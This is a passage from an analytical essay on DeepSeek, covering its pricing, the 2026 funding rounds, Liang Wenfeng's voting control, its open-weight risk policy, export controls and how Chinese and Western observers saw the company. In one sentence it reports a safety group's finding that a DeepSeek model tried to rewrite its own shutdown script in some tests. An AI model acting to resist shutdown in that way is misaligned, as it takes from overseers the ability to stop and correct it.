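On the other hand, a company with many customers can process their requests together and keep its chips busy. This advantage is harder to copy than code, since a small competitor with the same software may still leave its chips idle.

Liang also said that customers hardly respond to price within the current range. He thought doubling the price would nearly double DeepSeek's revenue, and cutting it further would bring in few new users. His account of cutting one price to a quarter complicates this claim. He said DeepSeek had first set that price high because it feared too much demand, but a high price could only have limited demand if customers did respond to it.

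Even if total AI use barely depends on price, customers who want V4 can buy it from another provider. If DeepSeek doubled its prices, its hardware would pay for itself in five months, and a competitor with seven times DeepSeek's costs could roughly break even over three years. Open weights therefore force some of the restraint that Liang describes as a choice. DeepSeek decided to raise its API prices by late August 2026, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026), so the ten-month figure may already be out of date.

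### Two funding rounds in five months

In 2023, Liang doubted that venture capitalists would fund research. In July 2024, he said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money; its problem then was getting chips.

By May 2026 money was a problem too. Liang told investors that even 50 billion yuan would not be enough for DeepSeek to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He said the training would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, not counting any for research. He also warned that the company could lose momentum if it couldn't keep its best people and expand its computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's account of a Wall Street Journal report.

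The first round closed in June and raised just over 50 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital invested 3 billion each, and China's national AI fund about 1 billion, as 机器之心 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek首次融资落地*. Some English coverage on 36Kr overstates these sums tenfold. Sinocism (2026) gives the total as 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion.

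DeepSeek began a second funding round in July, but the leak of Liang's remarks interrupted it. Some investors heard by word of mouth that the deal was on hold, reportedly because Liang was unhappy about the online coverage, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). The talks had reportedly resumed by 5 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026).

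It did not deter investors either. DeepSeek had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan before the pause and eventually raised about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (刘, 2026) cites media reports that Tencent and CATL each invested about 10 billion and that state-owned investors provided 27% of the total. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts, but TMTPOST reported that the company registered the change in ownership on 17 November.

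### Who holds the votes

In both rounds, investors other than the national AI fund put their money into limited partnerships that own shares in DeepSeek. The limited partners provide money and share in the gains, while a general partner runs the partnership and decides how to vote its shares. The general partner here is a company in which Liang holds 99%.

*DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67.42%. This is just above the two-thirds vote that Chinese company law requires for major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. He also controls how the partnerships vote.

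The national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek and has voting rights, but its stake was only about 0.28% after the first round, according to 敖 (2026) in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地*. The fund is also free to sell its shares, while the other first-round investors must hold theirs for five years.

DeepSeek could impose these terms because so many people wanted to invest. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that investors who asked for changes in the second round were told there was nothing to negotiate. DeepSeek vetted the people behind the investment funds and gave participants little information about itself. At least one state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure.

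### What could break the promise

The current investors can't outvote Liang, but he may need more money from them, and some are potential customers or partners. According to 虎嗅网's summary, Liang thought annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs. The second-round valuation is about 90 times that, so the investors are evidently hoping for a much larger business. That may be harder to build if anyone can sell DeepSeek's best model, though openness could suit investors such as Tencent, which can run the models on its own cloud.

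A stock market listing would add shareholders who can sell on any day and who expect regular results. A source confirmed to National Business Daily that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to 杭州网's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). In September DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, 严文韬, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse. It reportedly plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. The STAR Market allows founders to hold shares with extra votes, so Liang could keep control after a listing. The prospectus should give outsiders their first audited figures on what DeepSeek earns.

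The Chinese government could stop a release even if shareholders wanted it. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the alarm was overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. The draft is not yet law, but once an approval system exists, officials could later end automatic approval. The rule could then be used to block open-weight releases, because posting weights on a public website makes them available abroad.

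The most immediate limit is DeepSeek's own risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, which commits it to open weights in general but requires separate approval for releasing them. A model that is safe enough for DeepSeek to run on its own servers will not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. It probably reasons that a model no better than what people can already download adds little new danger.

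It makes practical sense to treat downloads differently, because DeepSeek can apply safeguards on its own servers but can't make people who download the weights keep them. About a week earlier, the safety group Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Under the new policy, the strongest model, which Liang told investors would also be open, will face the closest scrutiny before release.

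## How Chinese and Western observers explained the move

Few people who met Liang before 2023 expected much from his plans. The business partner who described him to the *Financial Times* as nerdy also said "We didn't take him seriously", according to Ma. Liang could say only that he wanted to build a huge cluster and that it would change the game. The partner thought only a giant like ByteDance or Alibaba could do that. The partner was probably speaking after DeepSeek had succeeded, though, and people tend to improve such stories in hindsight.

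Specialists noticed DeepSeek in May 2024, when it released V2. The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 interview. Andrew Carr, who used to work at OpenAI, applied V2's training setup to his own models. The wider public noticed DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1.

Some commentators then called R1 a Chinese propaganda operation. Gregory Allen rejected this in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He pointed out that researchers at US universities had already reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 papers. People still disagreed about why a hedge fund had built the models.

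### Curiosity and idealism

于 presented the project in 2023 as a kind of madness. In the 2024 article, she called Liang a technological idealist, one of the few people in Chinese tech who put right and wrong ahead of profit and loss. Wanning Sun, a media scholar in Sydney, took a similar view in UTS ACRI's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (2025). Sun thought Liang wanted to shake up China's AI companies and seemed neither in a hurry to make money nor keen to be a poster child for nation-building.

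DeepSeek has mostly behaved as this account would suggest. In July 2024 it was the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups without consumer applications, and it had not raised outside money. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the 2026 transcript, DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products in 2025 despite a rush of users that year, which a company seeking quick profits would be unlikely to consider.

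However, most of these accounts rely heavily on Liang's own statements. Sun worked from the two Waves interviews. Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, published shortly after R1, described those interviews as perhaps the only first-person accounts of the company.

Someone who knew Liang at university gives a more independent view in *What kind of person is DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng*. Liang was so quiet that many students on his course heard of him only when he won a national electronics contest. He supposedly spent the year between his two degrees building sensor systems, and did the hardware, software and algorithms himself. This suggests he liked hard engineering for its own sake, though it isn't evidence of an interest in AGI.

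ChinaTalk finds it hard to doubt Liang's conviction because he has put so much of his own wealth into DeepSeek. That argument is weaker for 2026 than for 2023. Liang invested 20 billion yuan in the first funding round, but his stake was worth about 415 billion yuan on paper at the second round's valuation, so someone with no interest in AGI might have made the same investment. In 2023 DeepSeek had no such valuation, and Liang doubted that venture capitalists would fund his research. But High-Flyer had already bought the chips, so the gamble cost less than it would have for a newcomer.

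### Pressure on quant funds, and the state

In *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, published in Fortune, Lazarus (2025) wrote that High-Flyer had suffered losses after crackdowns on quantitative trading, faced more pressure from regulators and "pivoted to align with China's growing focus on advanced AI". Lazarus does not say when this pressure came or name a source for the motive.

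Regulatory pressure cannot explain why High-Flyer bought the chips, because the firm had already built Fire-Flyer II when that pressure mounted in 2022. It could help explain why Liang turned the cluster over to language models, since he began recruiting in late 2022. But ChatGPT appeared at the same time, and it drew many Chinese companies with no trading business into language models too. Regulators may have made trading less attractive without much influencing what Liang did instead.

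The idea that Liang was following state priorities is harder to test, because the government had wanted advanced AI for years. Its 2017 strategy called for major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025. Allen notes how well DeepSeek's work matches that goal, but the goal was so broad that almost any successful AI laboratory would have matched it. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that China was pursuing a different approach to AI from America's, and named DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. If Chan is right, founding a laboratory devoted to AGI was not the most obvious way to please officials.

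Official recognition came once DeepSeek had results to show. In the week R1 came out, Liang attended a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on a draft government report, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, describes him sitting among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. The symposium took place before the sell-off of 27 January, so Chinese officials had noticed DeepSeek before most American investors did.

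Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that on 16 February several regions, including Guangdong and Jiangsu, announced that they had connected their government services to DeepSeek's models. The next day Liang was among the technology executives who met President Xi Jinping.

By 2026, Liang had "somewhat settled into the national-champion role", according to ChinaTalk. He spoke of a historic mission when discussing China's dependence on foreign chips, and said DeepSeek bought Huawei's chips mainly to support a domestic industry. He also told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk doubted that he meant this literally and interpreted it as an assurance that he would manage their money carefully.

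### Publicity for the fund

In 2023 Yu told Liang that some people suspected a quant fund talking about AI was only trying to draw attention to its real business. Liang replied that the fund no longer raised much money from the public.

That was true by 2023, because High-Flyer had closed to new money in December 2021. The firm also did not promote AGI as a trading tool. Days after the April 2023 announcement, its managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, wrote on WeChat that AGI "will not be used for trading stocks", according to *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023).

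Liang's reply does not cover 2021, when High-Flyer was still growing and a supercomputer might have impressed clients, although a billion yuan would have been a lot to spend on advertising.

High-Flyer also made little use of the publicity DeepSeek brought it. Pekingnology described the company as "absolutely radio silent" in the month after DeepSeek became famous. Its assets grew by little more than 10 billion yuan over the following year, less than its average return alone should have added, so the fame does not seem to have attracted a large inflow of money.

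### A strategy of restraint

Publicity may have been more useful for hiring. A company that gives away good models and publishes its methods will attract researchers, and many of its users will wish it well. In 2026 Liang called restraint a strategy, and some Chinese commentators believed him.

In *梁文锋的8个“不”和1个“要”*, a column on the leaked transcript, 数字力场 (2026) counts five uses of the word "restraint" and traces Liang's restraint to his years in trading. The columnist guesses that quantitative trading taught him to concentrate on the option most likely to succeed instead of backing every direction. That would be a surprising lesson to learn at a quant fund, since such funds usually spread their money over hundreds of shares.

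The strategy has partly succeeded. After R1, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek to their internal systems. ChinaTalk thinks that much of this was a fad but that some of the companies stayed as paying customers. Liang told investors that businesses were DeepSeek's largest source of income, and apparently gave a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026.

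Liang may have foreseen these benefits in 2023, but he did not publicly make the business case for openness until 2024. His strategy is easier to see in how he ran DeepSeek after V2 than in his decision to found it.

The columnist admires Liang but thinks he left important questions open. DeepSeek has no performance targets and little overtime, and the columnist doubts this can last if the company grows to thousands of employees and lists its shares. A more basic worry is that continual learning might not lead to AGI. If another company reached AGI through world models, which Liang has set aside, DeepSeek would have given up years of easier income for nothing.

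### Home-grown talent or cheap chips?

Liang's modesty also amused the columnist. Liang told investors that his team had no special ability, although he had said in 2024 that it consisted largely of new graduates and doctoral students from top universities.

Many Chinese commentators focused mainly on the team. Waves emphasized that everyone who worked on V2 had been trained in China, and contrasted this with a common belief that Americans are better at inventing things and Chinese companies at turning inventions into products. Industry insiders told Waves that V2 impressed people because DeepSeek had changed the model's basic design. One researcher said most companies would have rejected the idea behind multi-head latent attention at the planning stage because they lacked confidence.

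Xinmin Weekly was less sure what DeepSeek had proved, writing that R1 showed only that Liang could make a model about as good as OpenAI's latest. It also reprinted a question that DeepSeek's chatbot had generated when a media outlet asked it to play a journalist interviewing Liang. The question was whether DeepSeek's low costs came from better algorithms or from a kind of financial arbitrage, in which High-Flyer had bought cheap computing power early. According to the magazine, this question summed up most of the controversy.

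DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.576 million, covers the 2.788 million GPU-hours that V3's final training run took on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Early chip purchases cannot explain this figure, because the assumed price would be the same for a company that owned no chips. The figure excludes the many experiments before the final run, which High-Flyer's hardware and money helped support.

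Chinese observers also disagreed about how much computing power still mattered. State-owned media celebrated DeepSeek and Huawei as proof that China could break through American restrictions. Li Guojie, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in February 2025 that better algorithms did not remove the need for computing power, and that the US blockade kept China from the most advanced chipmaking. In 2026, when China's state semiconductor fund was reportedly about to invest in DeepSeek, an industry insider quoted by Huanqiu, a state-owned news site, saw the fund's move from chips into models as a sign that China wanted more control over its own AI.

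### Export controls and hidden chips

Allen's report treats High-Flyer as a sensible place for an AI laboratory to begin. Trading firms often run their own data centres and work hard to speed them up, and leading American AI companies told CSIS that they recruit engineers from such firms. But most of the report is about American policy, which many other commentators in Washington also wanted to discuss.

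In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia slowed only the connections to make the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell in China until the government closed the gap in October 2023. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s. Allen therefore attributes much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in the first rules.

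Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued instead that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to become efficient. Allen replied that every leading AI company wants efficiency, and that High-Flyer had pursued it before the controls existed. Fire-Flyer II supports his argument, because in 2021 its engineers chose slower connections and wrote software to make up for them, even though they could still have bought Nvidia's best servers. The controls probably made this existing skill more valuable.

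Allen appears to misstate one of Liang's remarks when he writes that Liang blamed US chip restrictions for Chinese companies needing two to four times as much computing power. The numbers match the 2024 Waves interview, but there Liang blamed weaker model designs, training methods and use of data. He did say in the same interview that the chip bans were DeepSeek's real problem, which supports Allen's broader point.

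Other Americans suspected DeepSeek of hiding its best chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, alleged in January 2025 that it was using advanced Nvidia chips in violation of the export rules, and Elon Musk agreed. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China, along with other chips. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's techniques suit chips with slow connections. This makes its account of training V3 on H800s more believable but does not show what other chips the company had.

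The 2026 transcript gives the suspicion some support. Liang reportedly said that Chinese competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He probably meant Nvidia chips covered by the US restrictions. The remark does not show that DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on such chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, but the figure covers the whole country.

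American critics also questioned how original the research was. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. Allen thought the evidence was strong because the output of early DeepSeek models often identified them as ChatGPT. But a model could also learn this from ChatGPT conversations posted online. And distillation would not explain the design changes in V2, which specialists had praised months earlier.

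In June 2026, reports appeared that the US had planned to restrict American exports to DeepSeek by adding it to the Entity List, over allegations that it supported China's military and intelligence services. The White House held back to avoid raising tensions, according to *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026). Even if the allegation is true, it concerns what DeepSeek did after it became important and does not show that the state helped found it.

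Supporters of export controls have cited both DeepSeek's successes and its shortcomings to defend the policy. FAI's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* warned that easing the rules would let China buy enough chips to overtake the United States. When V4 came out in 2026, Chris McGuire argued in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the model showed the American lead was holding and the controls were working. Both arguments could be right, but in that case DeepSeek's results do little to settle whether the policy is a good one.

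Allen takes a middle position on export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 he thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with very aggressive controls. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that December, Allen (2025) said the controls had both helped and hindered Chinese companies at different times. But he called computing power America's largest advantage, and thought that without the controls China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also for CSIS, is more doubtful, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

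### A mission statement without safety

ChinaTalk noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement, about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, did not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. A mission statement is weak evidence of a company's concerns, but the 2026 transcript strengthens the criticism because Liang discussed the route to AGI in detail without raising its dangers.

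DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy addresses the risks, but it came more than three years after the founding, so it is little evidence of whether Liang thought about them in 2023. ChinaTalk suggests that he may be less worried than others about where a race to AGI could lead.
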